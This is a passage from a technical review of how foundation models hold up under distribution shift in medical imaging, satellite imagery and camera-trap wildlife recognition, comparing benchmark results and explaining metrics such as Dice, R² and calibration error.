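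This test uses new hospitals but examines only the feature space, so it does not measure whether a tumour classifier trained on data from one group of hospitals makes fewer mistakes at another. Fine-tuning also improved general performance, raising the average score on 63 slide-level tasks from 54.9 to 56.6, so the index rose without losing useful information. Those tasks do not isolate the effect of a new hospital either.

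In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of additional weights on images with strong random changes. They found fewer signs of dataset-specific information in the foundation model's features.

Existing models look better under controlled changes of stain and scanner. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven AI models on soft-tissue tumours. Several foundation models, including Virchow and the second version of UNI, were encouragingly robust, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. The benefit of varied stains agrees with the large benefit of random colour changes on Camelyon17. Adding a few such slides may weaken the link between colour and diagnosis with little effort, but it can't reproduce every difference at a new hospital, such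 as a different mix of patients.

### Three-dimensional scans

*nnFoundation* (Harsy, Wald and colleagues, 2026) compared large-scale pretraining with training from scratch on new data sources. The team pretrained two models on 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET volumes from 125 institutional and public datasets. The models learned by reconstructing hidden parts of the scans, so this pretraining needed no labels.

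The shift tests used segmentation, in which a model marks the voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that belong to an organ or tumour. The Dice score measures how well the model's region A overlaps with an expert's region B:

Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|).

A perfect match scores 100 points. If the model marks 100 voxels, the expert marks 80, and 72 voxels are in both sets, the score is 144 / 180 = 0.80, or 80 points.

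Harsy and colleagues trained each model on one dataset, then tested it on that dataset and on another for the same task. The second dataset could differ in hospital, scanner, scanning procedure and patients. The table shows averages over seven pairs of datasets for two earlier foundation models and the better of the two nnFoundation models. The last column is the OOD score divided by the ID score.

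| Model | ID Dice | OOD Dice | Share of ID score retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | About 80.5 | 70.4 | 87.4% |
| CURIA | 71.7 | 62.7 | 87.5% |
| Merlin | 81.4 | 70.5 | 86.7% |
| nnFoundation | 84.4 | 74.9 | 88.8% |

Pretraining raised the OOD score by 4.5 points, a substantial improvement for a hospital that needs accurate outlines. But it also raised the ID score by almost 4 points, so the gap narrowed only from about 10 points to 9.5. The share of performance retained on new data rose by only 1.4 percentage points.

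A higher retained share also does not prove effective robustness, because a better ID score alone can raise it. Seven pairs of datasets, with one average score per model, are too few to tell whether nnFoundation did better under shift than its higher ID score would predict.

Pretraining on medical scans does not guarantee an advantage, as the results for the earlier foundation models show. Merlin scored about the same on OOD data as a model trained from scratch, and CURIA scored nearly 8 points lower. CURIA processes a scan one slice at a time, which may hurt its performance on this task. The model trained from scratch was also a strong baseline. It used nnU-Net, which adapts its design to each dataset, and none of the earlier foundation models beat nnU-Net across the 34 ordinary segmentation datasets either.

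Harsy and colleagues reduced the risk of leakage by removing 88,477 volumes that overlapped with their test datasets or other known benchmarks. They also sent the models to outside partners, who tested them on data that the team could not access. Pretraining helped on that data too, most of all when labelled scans were scarce. The team did not separate the effects of the amount, diversity and curation of the pretraining data, so it is unclear which produced the gain.

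### Performance at new hospitals

Some foundation models have done well at hospitals outside their training data. EAGLE, a fine-tuned version of the pathology model Prov-GigaPath, predicts from a slide whether a lung tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene, which affects the choice of drugs. Its developers measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random tumour with the mutation higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5.

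According to *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), EAGLE's AUC was higher across external centres (0.870) than on internal data (0.847). It reached 0.890 in a silent trial with 197 samples, in which the model ran on new patients' slides but its predictions did not affect their care. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* reports that these slides did not exist when the developers finalised the model, so the slides could not have leaked into its training data.

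A later study, *Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction*, was less favourable. It applied EAGLE to 1,759 patients from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston and found an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.89 on TCGA slides. DeepGEM, another model for the same task, fell from 0.88 to 0.68. The two models performed almost equally well on TCGA, so a hospital could not have predicted from those results that DeepGEM would do much worse on its own patients.

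EAGLE's external results show that a pathology foundation model can support good predictions at new hospitals, but not how much pretraining contributed. Measuring that would require testing the same network without pretraining. Differences in the mix of patients may make some hospitals' slides easier to predict from, which could explain why the external score was higher than the internal one.

Other medical models' performance has dropped more. A foundation model fine-tuned to grade diabetic eye disease had an AUC of 0.943 on its own dataset and 0.822 on another, according to the same review that reports EAGLE's results. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes PulmoFoundation, which was created by continuing Virchow2's pretraining on about 40,000 lung slides. Its AUC for distinguishing benign from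 malignant biopsies was 0.970 on internal data and 0.916 at an external hospital. General pathology models still did worse at that hospital, with AUCs of 0.893 for UNI and 0.818 for CHIEF.

Prospective tests remain rare in pathology. *STEP* (2026) cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries, of which only EAGLE's was for a model that analyzes routinely stained tissue slides. A later prospective study tested PulmoFoundation on 1,357 consecutive patients and found an average AUC of 0.923 over 11 tasks. That study took place at Nanfang Hospital in Guangzhou, which had also supplied the internal biopsy data, so it did not test the model at a new hospital.

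## Satellite images from new regions, sensors and years

Models pretrained on satellite images seem to handle new regions and sensors no better than models pretrained on ordinary photographs. In a 2026 test covering five types of shift, both kinds of model lost about as much performance on new data as models trained only on the task's own labels. Satellite pretraining did help when labels were scarce.

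### How satellite images vary

When a model maps buildings or crops in a new country, the roofs, field sizes and plants differ from those in its training images. Even a single field may be bare in March, green in June and yellow in August.

Images also differ by sensor. The most detailed images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite mission with free data, have 10-metre pixels. The satellite version of DINOv3, a large image model, was trained on images with 0.6-metre pixels. A house 10 metres square would fill one Sentinel-2 pixel but about 280 pixels in DINOv3's training images. Sentinel-2 also records infrared bands that ordinary cameras lack, and Sentinel-1 uses radar.

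Web photographs cover little of this variation, since most show a scene from the ground, in three colours, at one moment. Stewart, Fang and colleagues (2026) add in *Earth Embeddings* that clouds obscure satellite images, that the intervals between images are irregular, and that neighbouring places tend to look alike.

Developers have therefore built geospatial foundation models, which they pretrain mainly on satellite archives. The early models used small datasets by web standards, even though the European Space Agency's Copernicus archives alone held over 66,000 terabytes. *PANGAEA* (Marsocci, Jia and colleagues, 2024) puts the pretraining data of two well-known models, Prithvi and Satlas, at 1 and 30 terabytes, compared with over 200 for LAION-5B, a web collection. A large archive can still have uneven coverage, and *SHRUG-FM* (Cohrs, Osika and colleagues, 2025) reports that geospatial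 models often fail in environments that were rare in their pretraining data.

### EarthShift

*EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026) assembled pairs of datasets for 11 tasks. The two datasets in a pair share a task but differ in, for example, source, period, location or sensor. The paper tested eight geospatial foundation models, along with general vision models and fully supervised ones.

In *EarthShift*, the geospatial models consistently did around 20% worse on out-of-distribution data than on in-distribution data, regardless of their design, size, pretraining or fine-tuning method. The paper's abstract gives the average drop as 15–20%. The general and fully supervised models were about as robust as the geospatial ones. No model was best on all five types of shift, and with full fine-tuning, each of the top three led on one or two.

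Doerksen and Kerner rank the models by a percentage, ρ, averaged over the five types of shift, where higher is better. They call it "effective robustness", but so far in this report that term has meant OOD accuracy above a line fitted to models without extra pretraining. The project page describes comparing each model's ID and OOD performance and doesn't mention such a line, so ρ seems closer to the share of performance retained, as in the tests on medical scans.

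EarthShift is strong evidence that satellite pretraining does not reduce the relative drop in scores from ID to OOD data. But models with the same relative drop can differ in OOD accuracy, so pretraining may still be worth using.

Part of the drop may also come from one dataset being harder than the other, as with the wheat fields in WILDS, or from the two sources defining their labels differently. *RSPDBench* (2026) makes a related criticism, that EarthShift and similar benchmarks typically change several factors at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused a failure. These problems matter less for comparing groups of models, since all of them are tested on the same pairs.

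### Training everywhere except Africa

In *MMEarth-Bench*, Gordon, Belongie and colleagues (2026) collected labels from around the world for five tasks and kept every African example for the OOD test. They chose Africa because field measurements there are often scarce, so people may have to use models trained elsewhere. Four of the tasks are to estimate the mass of vegetation above ground and the soil's nitrogen, organic carbon and acidity. The fifth is to predict which of 100 mammal species have ranges covering a place. Each example comes with 12 kinds of data, including optical and radar images, elevation, climate and land-cover maps.

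The team fine-tuned eight pretrained models and trained two small networks from scratch, one on colour images alone and one on all 12 kinds of data. When trained on all the labels, every model did significantly worse in Africa than on the in-distribution test for four of the five tasks, the exception being vegetation mass.

The network trained from scratch on all 12 kinds of data did surprisingly well. Its average rank among the ten models was

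- first on the ID test with all the training labels;
- fourth on the ID test with 5% of the labels;
- fourth in Africa with all the labels.

The network without pretraining fell from first to fourth in Africa, which suggests that pretraining helped there. Many of the pretrained models had already learned from unlabelled African images, and Gordon and colleagues think this was most useful for soil carbon and acidity. But the network's extra inputs may also have led it to overfit to the other continents. Two pretrained models, TerraMind and Galileo, sometimes did worse on African soils when given several kinds of data instead of optical images alone.

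The comparison also somewhat understates the benefit of pretraining, because no pretrained model could use all 12 kinds of data. Among the models limited to colour images, the network trained from scratch ranked poorly overall, although it matched or beat at least one pretrained model on four tasks. Pretraining on satellite images had little advantage over pretraining on web images here, as the two versions of DINOv3, one pretrained on each, performed similarly.

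The size of the African drop is hard to interpret. For all tasks except species, the score is

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the true values).

If a soil property varies less within Africa than elsewhere, R² would be lower there even if the predictions were equally accurate. For example, with a mean squared error of 1, R² is 0.75 when the variance is 4 and 0.5 when it is 2. None of the models trained on African labels, so there is no reference for how well a model could do there. The in-distribution test may also be easy, because the random split can place test locations close to training locations.

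#### Adjusting a model to each place

Gordon and colleagues also tried to adapt the models without African labels. During training, each model learned to perform its main task and to reconstruct all 12 kinds of data. At test time, it reconstructed the data for a batch of eight locations, used the errors to adjust its weights over a few steps, then made its predictions. It returned to its original weights before the next batch.

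This improved average performance on every task, and the gains for vegetation mass and soil carbon were larger in Africa than on the in-distribution test. The models still underestimated high values of vegetation mass, nitrogen and carbon. The network trained from scratch also improved, so the benefit did not depend on pretraining.

### Other evidence on new regions

Studies of farmland also found that models performed worse in new regions. *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models for Agriculture Applications* (Shang, 2026) tested three geospatial models on crop mapping in four US states. The models did much worse in unseen regions and missed rare crops. Stewart and colleagues describe a study of US farmland by Ma and others that used features from AlphaEarth, Google's geospatial model. Models using these features were competitive when trained and tested in the same area but less robust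 in a new one.

The main contrary evidence comes from *Analysing Satellite Imagery Classification Under Spatial Domain Shift Across Geographic Regions* (Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli, 2026), which introduced DSGR, a large dataset for testing satellite image classifiers in new regions. Recent methods designed to generalise to new domains all had similarly weak results, and ordinary training combined with CLIP beat the best of them.

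The DSGR result is good evidence that web pretraining can raise accuracy in new regions. It does not show that CLIP narrowed the accuracy gap between familiar and new regions, because a model can outperform others in a new region by being better everywhere, as fine-tuned CLIP may have done on FMoW. The result is still a reason to try CLIP before a more complicated training method when mapping an unfamiliar region.

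Location data may also help. *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* (2025) reports that location encoders (networks that turn coordinates into features), including pretrained ones, improved robustness to regional shifts on two of the WILDS satellite datasets. This may be because the same visual sign can mean different things in different places, like the metal roofs in PovertyMap.

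The evidence on fine-tuning is mixed. EarthShift found that the fine-tuning method made little difference to robustness. *Auditing GeoFM Evaluation for Field-Extent Segmentation* (2026), a study of models that outline farm fields, found that fine-tuned models did worse across regions than models with fixed pretrained features. On FMoW, however, CLIP did much worse with fixed features than with full fine-tuning. These results could all be correct if features from satellite pretraining suit farm fields better than CLIP's features suit FMoW.

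### New sensors and the strength of simple baselines

PANGAEA covers 11 datasets, with tasks ranging from finding marine debris to mapping damaged buildings. It mostly tests whether satellite pretraining raises accuracy on these tasks, not how much accuracy drops when images come from a new source.

With all the training labels, a U-Net, a standard network for labelling each pixel, beat most of the pretrained geospatial models despite having no pretraining itself. With 10% of the labels, some geospatial models beat the U-Net, including CROMA, which was pretrained on radar and optical images, but the geospatial models' average performance was still not consistently better.

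Much depended on whether the pretraining images resembled the task's images, which fits the view that pretraining helps less when its data covers the new images poorly. Models pretrained on sharp colour images, such as Scale-MAE, did poorly on tasks that needed many spectral bands. Most models pretrained on coarser images fell behind on sharp ones, although CROMA and DOFA did not. A U-Net trained on the task avoids this mismatch because it learns from the task's own bands and resolution.

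*GeoCrossBench* tests new sensors more directly, by giving models images from satellites whose bands do not overlap with those in the training data. Even the best existing geospatial models did not beat general-purpose models such as DINOv3, though ChiViT, a new model built for this purpose, did. In another test, the images included extra bands as well as the familiar ones, and every model's performance fell by 5–25%, which suggests that a model may do better without bands it has not learned to use.

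### Growing seasons and later years

Changes within a year help distinguish crops that look alike on any one date but grow and ripen at different times. However, change from one year to the next can be a distribution shift, such as when a warm spring brings growth forward or new buildings gradually change a city.

In *ANALEMMA ∞*, López-Cifuentes, Martínez-Ferrer and Bravo Pérez-Villar (2026) studied the first kind of change. ANALEMMA's six datasets cover at least a full growing season, whereas earlier benchmarks gave models one image or a handful of dates. The team kept each pretrained model fixed, trained a small network on its features, and compared the results with those of networks trained from scratch on the satellite data.

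The table shows four of the tasks. TESSERA v2 was among the strongest pretrained models. The table reports weighted F1 for tree genera and mean intersection over union (mIoU) for crop maps. For each class, mIoU divides the overlap between the predicted and true areas by the total area the two cover together, then averages over classes. All scores are out of 100.

| Task | Share of labels | From scratch, one date | From scratch, monthly images | TESSERA v2 |
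|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree genera, Germany | 1% | 20.6 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| | All | 37.1 | 69.5 | 76.0 |
| Crops, France | 1% | 9.1 | 22.1 | 28.9 |
| | All | 39.0 | 62.6 | 66.7 |
| Crops, Austria | 1% | 10.5 | 16.4 | 31.4 |
| | All | 37.5 | 46.9 | 59.9 |
| Crops, South Sudan | 10% | 19.9 | 41.3 | 37.4 |
| | All | 28.3 | 61.5 | 60.9 |

In France, when training used all the labels, replacing single-date images with monthly ones added 23.6 points. Switching to TESSERA, a pretrained model, added another 4.1. Some of the first gain came from radar, which the monthly version also included, and some of the second may have come from TESSERA's more frequent images. Across the benchmark, the monthly network trained from scratch outranked most foundation models. Pretraining helped most when labels were scarce, although in South Sudan it did not help at either label level. The South Sudan test has only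 67 image patches, so small differences could be due to chance.

ANALEMMA does not train on one year and test on a later one, so its results do not show whether a model trained on one growing season works on the next. EarthShift includes pairs from different periods, and FMoW tests on later years, but FMoW mostly covers buildings and land use. A crop model that relies on the timing of growth could respond quite differently to a new year, and a large pretraining set would help only if it included enough years with unusual weather.

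### Confidence under shift

A user mapping a remote region often cannot check a model's predictions and may rely on its confidence scores instead. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted the predictions into 15 groups by confidence and calculated

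ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in group b, N is the total, and accuracy_b and confidence_b are the group's averages. Suppose a model classifies 100 images. It is 90% confident about 60 of them and gets 45 right (75%). It is 60% confident about the other 40 and gets 24 right (60%). The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

The team tested 16 fixed image encoders, including eight pretrained on satellite or aerial images and seven on ordinary photographs. For classification, they trained a linear probe on each encoder's features from clean images, then added synthetic cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five severity levels.

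| Pretraining | Accuracy, clean images | ECE, clean images | ECE, cloud at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite or aerial images | 84.7% | 0.034 | 0.400 |
| Ordinary photographs | 83.9% | 0.038 | 0.241 |

On clean images, the two groups of models performed almost equally. Under shift, the group pretrained on satellite images was slightly less accurate on average, and its calibration was worse for all three kinds of damage at every level. Nearly all the models became overconfident.

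Some of the accuracy loss was unavoidable because, at the highest severity level, where average accuracy fell to 15%, cloud covers the whole image. A useful model would still become less confident on such images. Discarding the least confident 10% of predictions improved accuracy on clean images, but the benefit disappeared as the damage became severe, so this filtering alone doesn't solve the problem.

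Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides a model's scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Lehmann and colleagues chose the constant using clean images, as a developer without damaged examples would have to do. The satellite group's expected calibration error (ECE) under level 3 cloud barely changed, from 0.400 to 0.403. Another classifier, based on Gaussian processes, roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

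The satellite encoders' features changed less when the images were damaged, even though they lost as much useful information. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the linear probe's input therefore showed little sign of the damage. However, one encoder with similarly stable features, Panopticon, was the least overconfident of all. The two groups also differed in network design, size and training method, so the experiment doesn't prove that satellite pretraining caused the overconfidence.

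The results may not carry over to new regions, because synthetic image corruption was a poor guide to natural shifts in the ImageNet experiments. The team also did not test full fine-tuning. Still, the results are a reason not to treat a linear-probed geospatial model's high confidence as proof that it is working in new conditions. SHRUG-FM combines the model's uncertainty with two checks for unfamiliar data, one on the input and one on the model's features. When Cohrs and colleagues applied it to mapping burnt land, higher unfamiliarity scores were associated with lower performance in specific environments.

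### Different scores for the same model

Papers in this field often claim progress by comparing a new model's scores with those in earlier papers. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (Corley, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) audited 152 papers to check how well such scores agree. It found 252 cases in which at least two papers reported scores for the same model on the same benchmark, using the same metric and general method, such as a linear probe.

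Most of the reported scores agreed closely, with a median difference of 0.1 points, but 47 cases differed by at least 5 points, and 18 of those by at least 10. (Lehmann and colleagues and López-Cifuentes and colleagues both cite the audit as finding 46 differences of at least 10 points, a figure that probably comes from an earlier version.) On a dataset of cashew plantations, one paper reported an mIoU of 30.1 for CROMA and another reported 62.2. Corley and colleagues could not establish whether the two papers had used the same decoder, the part of the network that turns features into a map.

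When a new model beats a score copied from another paper by 5 points, the gain may come from a different decoder, image size or data split. Even a fair comparison may not show why a model is better, because developers often change the network and the pretraining data together. Of the 126 papers that described their pretraining data, 94 used a combination of data that no other paper used. Corley and colleagues cite earlier work in which the apparent advantage of geospatial models over ImageNet pretraining shrank or vanished once researchers matched image sizes and data distributions.

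Combining results from different papers can distort estimates of the drop under shift at least as much as it distorts model rankings. Subtracting one paper's out-of-distribution score from another paper's in-distribution score could produce a large gap even without a shift. EarthShift and MMEarth-Bench avoid this problem by each testing all their models within one study, so their model comparisons deserve more weight than rankings assembled from several papers.

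The choice of test locations can affect scores as much as a move to a new region. López-Cifuentes and colleagues split the same Austrian crop data into training and test areas in two ways. Switching from one split to the other lowered the models' scores by 7 to 23 points and reversed the ranking of three pairs of models, although the country, year and satellites stayed the same. One likely reason is that nearby fields resemble each other, so a test field is easier when the training data includes its neighbours. An ID test made easier in this way would enlarge the reported OOD gap, as with tissue patches from familiar slides.

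## Wildlife photographs from new cameras

Photographs from a single camera trap look alike because the background stays the same. Classifiers can come to rely on that background, as happens on the iWildCam dataset, and then do worse at new cameras. Models trained on large wildlife collections now detect animals at new sites reliably, but are much less reliable at identifying the species.

### The first measurements

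*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) measured the drop in accuracy at new locations using 57,868 photographs from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. Because all the cameras were in one region, the animals were broadly the same at each location while the backgrounds differed.

Even people found it hard to identify the animals in the photographs. Some animals were far away or hidden by bushes, and others stood so close that only part of the body was visible. Their colouring often matched the background, and poor light at night caused blur. Each location also had its own mix of species, a few common and many rare. Biologists often identify an animal in a difficult frame by looking at others from the same burst.

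Beery and colleagues trained on ten cameras and kept nine others for the OOD test. The ID test used photographs from the training cameras, taken on different days. The classifier was pretrained on ImageNet and distinguished 15 kinds of animal. A separate detector drew boxes around animals. The detection metric, mean average precision (mAP), is higher when the detector gives correct boxes more confidence than false ones.

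| Task | Familiar cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the animal, whole photograph | 19.1% error | 41.0% error |
| Naming the animal, photograph cropped to the animal | 8.1% error | 19.6% error |
| Naming the animal, cropped, using the whole burst | 7.1% error | 15.8% error |
| Finding the animal, single photograph | 77.6 mAP | 71.4 mAP |
| Finding the animal, using the whole burst | 86.2 mAP | 85.4 mAP |

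Cropping removed most of the background and cut the gap in classification error between familiar and new cameras from 22.0 to 11.4 points. But the error rate was still more than twice as high at new cameras. The overall mix of species was similar in the two groups of cameras, so it probably doesn't explain the higher error.

More photographs from the same cameras helped little. Using all the available training images instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy at new cameras only from 80.6% to 83.4%. The team fitted lines to the results for each species and estimated that a classifier needed 500 examples of a species to reach a certain error rate at familiar cameras and 10,000 to reach it at new ones. This twentyfold difference is rough because the lines fitted the results loosely.

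Going from two cameras to ten did not help much either, though the team expected many more cameras to narrow the gap. A later project on bighorn sheep supports the idea that varied backgrounds matter. According to AIhub's *Wildlife researchers train AI to better identify animal species* (2025), the project's model was about as accurate at new sites in the same region as at the training sites, provided the training images had enough background variation. It reached almost 90% accuracy with 10,000 training images, but recognizing one species in one region is an easier task.

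The size of the drop varies between studies. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) cites work by Schneider and others in which the best of six networks pretrained on ImageNet fell from 95.6% accuracy at its training locations to 68.7% at new ones. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) describes a more successful model in Gabon, which was 90% accurate on photographs from 227 independent camera stations.

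### ImageNet accuracy as a guide to wildlife accuracy

In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested whether the network with the best ImageNet score is also the best starting point for practical tasks such as classifying wildlife photographs. They fine-tuned 19 ImageNet networks, with ImageNet accuracy from 57% to 83%, on six practical datasets. For the networks above 70%, they fitted a line relating ImageNet accuracy to the score on each task. A slope of 0.1 means that 10 extra points on ImageNet go with one extra point on the task.

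| Task | Slope | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins in human cells | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Melanoma | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Land use in satellite images (EuroSAT) | 0.00 | 0.05 |

The camera-trap slope is small, and the weak correlation makes it uncertain. Still, a CLIP model with 85.4% ImageNet accuracy outperformed the other networks on this task, scoring 83.4%. Its training also used extra random changes to the images, so pretraining may not explain all of its advantage.

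A flat line can mean that the networks have no room to improve. This may be true of EuroSAT, where accuracy was already above 98%, but there was room to improve on diabetic eye disease, where stronger random changes to the images' colour and geometry raised the score even though better ImageNet networks did not.

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt took their camera-trap images from Beery and colleagues' collection but used only the test set from familiar locations. Their result is therefore about transfer from ImageNet to another task, not distribution shift between cameras. It does not conflict with accuracy on the line, which compares familiar and new data for the same task.

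*BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) compared 46 newer models on nine ecological tasks, including iWildCam. It kept each model's features fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top of them. ImageNet accuracy accounted for 34% of the variation in the models' average scores. The rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the ecological average was 0.55 for all the models and 0.42 for those above 75% on ImageNet. For these better models, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the task score was below 0.25 on iWildCam and two other tasks.

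Some of this decline is expected, because models with similar ImageNet scores are harder to rank. The 0.42 is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.65. But models with the same ImageNet accuracy can differ greatly on wildlife. AIMv2 and DINOv2, two general vision models, both scored 86.7% on ImageNet, but their macro F1 scores on iWildCam were 20.5 and 30.5.

Stevens reports one iWildCam score per model, so the study does not measure how much each model's score drops at new cameras. The study also keeps the models' features fixed, which understates what full fine-tuning could achieve. The scores are lower than the CLIP linear-probe results described earlier, but the two sets are not comparable because the procedures differed.

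### Wildlife models at new sites

Many current systems use two models. The first, often MegaDetector, draws boxes around animals, people and vehicles without naming the species. The second classifies the animal inside each box. SpeciesNet, Google's global system, pairs MegaDetector with a classifier that has more than 2,000 labels. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) explains that SpeciesNet also filters its predictions by the country where the photograph was taken, and gives a genus, family or broader group when its confidence in the species is low.

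Google trained SpeciesNet on more than 65 million images. Google Research's *Where wild things roam* reports that, in tests on separate camera-trap projects, SpeciesNet detected 99.4% of the images containing animals. It named a species 83% of the time, and 94.5% of those names were correct, so it gave the right species about 78% of the time. The research paper behind the system, *To crop or not to crop* by Ahumada, Beery and colleagues (2024), cautions that AI tools still have difficulty with small animals and are less accurate outside the ecosystems they were trained on.

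#### A test in Britain

Fergus tested SpeciesNet on 20,212 photographs from MammalWeb, a British project in which volunteers upload camera-trap images. The test also included DeepFaune, a classifier for European wildlife built on the general vision model DINOv3, and two versions of DeepFaune that Fergus had fine-tuned on British animals. The photographs contain 14 species, and 2,857 photographs show no animal.

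The British training data accidentally included some MammalWeb photographs. Fergus removed every burst that contained an exact copy, but other photographs from the same cameras could remain. A stricter test therefore used only the 1,850 photographs from contributors with no known overlap.

The models also use different labels. DeepFaune, for example, has one label for all squirrels, so it can't distinguish red squirrels from grey ones. Fergus scored every model both on exact species and on DeepFaune's coarser labels. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, including empty photographs correctly identified as empty.

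| Model | Exact species, all photographs | Coarser groups, all photographs | Exact species, stricter test | Coarser groups, stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeciesNet | 59.0 | 73.4 | 61.6 | 79.1 |
| DeepFaune 1.5.0 | 56.5 | 91.4 | 51.5 | 89.9 |
| DeepFaune-UK 1.2 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 90.3 | 90.5 |
| DeepFaune-UK 1.3 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 90.6 |

Fine-tuning on British animals raised DeepFaune's exact-species accuracy by more than 30 points, mostly because it gave the model the right labels. On the coarser groups, the original DeepFaune did slightly better than the fine-tuned version on the full set and about equally well on the stricter test. SpeciesNet has labels for all the relevant squirrels and birds, but it often predicted a broader category, such as "rabbit and hare family" for 2,609 photographs. A broader category is sensible when the model is uncertain, but a survey may still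 need the species.

The fine-tuned models also made mistakes that tests at familiar sites had not revealed. At its training sites, version 1.2 had an F1 score of 0.99 for both red and grey squirrels. The MammalWeb photographs included three of a red squirrel, all from one burst, and both British versions labelled all three as grey squirrels. Three photographs are too few to estimate an error rate, but the mistake could be serious if a trap for invasive grey squirrels relied on the model, because red squirrels are protected.

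Switching to a newer starting model had mixed effects. Version 1.3 mislabelled fewer roe deer as fallow deer than version 1.2 did (126 versus 407), but more as muntjac (203 versus 42).

#### Results at 546 cameras

An average over many sites can hide large differences between them. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) examined 546 cameras separately. They used BioCLIP 2, a version of CLIP trained on images of living things and their names, without training it on photographs from these cameras. Its accuracy, with each species weighted equally, averaged 84.3% across cameras, compared with 72.3% for the original CLIP.

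BioCLIP 2 was more than 90% accurate at 161 cameras but 50% to 80% accurate at 162 others. The model's confidence was only moderately correlated with its accuracy at a camera, so an ecologist could not reliably use confidence to predict whether the model would work at a new site.

These results depend on knowing which animals live near each camera. Jeon and colleagues gave the model a list of the local species, as an ecologist often could. On a sample of ten cameras, accuracy fell from 82.5% to 37.8% when the model had to choose from all 1,096 labels in the collection. The main test also left out very rare species and photographs in which MegaDetector did not detect an animal with high confidence, so accuracy on an unfiltered set would probably be lower.

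Fine-tuning the model on labelled photographs from a site can make it less accurate there. At 20 cameras, ordinary fine-tuning on earlier photographs reduced average accuracy on later ones from 75.8% to 53.2%. The two most common species made up about 71% of the photographs at a typical camera, so fine-tuning can teach the model to overpredict them. A method that changed fewer weights and corrected for the imbalance raised accuracy to 82.2%. The drop under ordinary fine-tuning fits the earlier evidence that pretraining does not protect a model from biases in its fine-tuning data.

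### Finding an animal and naming it

Detecting animals seems to work better at new sites than identifying their species. In Beery and colleagues' experiment, the detector's score was almost the same at familiar and new cameras when it could use the whole burst, while the classifier's error rate still more than doubled. The metrics differ, so one can't compare the drops exactly, but the contrast is large. This is probably because many species share a general outline, while telling two species apart can depend on details that distance or poor light hides.

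Fergus's results are consistent with this, although they do not include a matching test at familiar cameras.

| Model | Animal photographs given an animal label | Empty photographs given an animal label |
|---|---|---|
| SpeciesNet | 98.2% | 7.4% |
| DeepFaune 1.5.0 | 96.5% | 11.3% |
| DeepFaune-UK 1.2 | 99.4% | 29.7% |

The British model missed the fewest animals but had by far the most false alarms. Its classifier had no "empty" label, so it could not reject a box that the detector had drawn around a bush. A few of the false alarms were real animals that the human reviewers had missed. Fergus found at least five in a random sample of 48.

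Detectors have clearly improved since 2018. The detectors that Beery and colleagues tested produced about 99 false boxes for every correct one when set to find 95% of the animals. SpeciesNet found more than 95% of the animals in Fergus's photographs, with false alarms on only 7.4% of the empty photographs. The two figures count different things and come from different places, but the difference is far too large for measurement alone to explain.

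A good detector can save an ecologist most of the work of filtering out empty photographs, even if a person still has to check the species. Washington State University's *AI cuts wildlife tracking time from months to days* reports that ecologists could apparently also rely on AI labels for many common species in their standard models, though very rare and easily confused species were still a problem.

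### General web images and wildlife images

*BioCLIP 2* (Gu, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) compared general and biological models on five camera-trap datasets. The table shows the models' average accuracy zero-shot and with five labelled examples of each species.

| Model | Pretraining images | Zero-shot accuracy | Accuracy with five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | General web images | 29.5% | 53.9% |
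| SigLIP | General web images | 33.7% | 56.9% |
| DINOv2 | General images without labels | Not tested | 66.8% |
| BioTrove-CLIP | iNaturalist photographs | 10.7% | 47.9% |
| BioCLIP | About 10 million images of living things | 31.7% | 54.3% |
| BioCLIP 2 | 214 million images of living things | 53.9% | 67.7% |

Training on biological images did not guarantee better results. BioTrove-CLIP was trained on wildlife photographs from iNaturalist but did worse than CLIP. Most of those photographs were taken by people, usually in good light, and look quite different from a night-time image with a blurred animal at the edge of the frame.

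BioCLIP 2 was trained on a much more varied collection, which included museum specimens and 617,800 camera-trap photographs. These were only about 0.3% of the total, and BioCLIP 2 is also a larger network than BioCLIP and BioTrove-CLIP, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the camera-trap photographs contributed. Gu and colleagues removed near-copies of the test images from the training data, but this would not remove other photographs from the same cameras.

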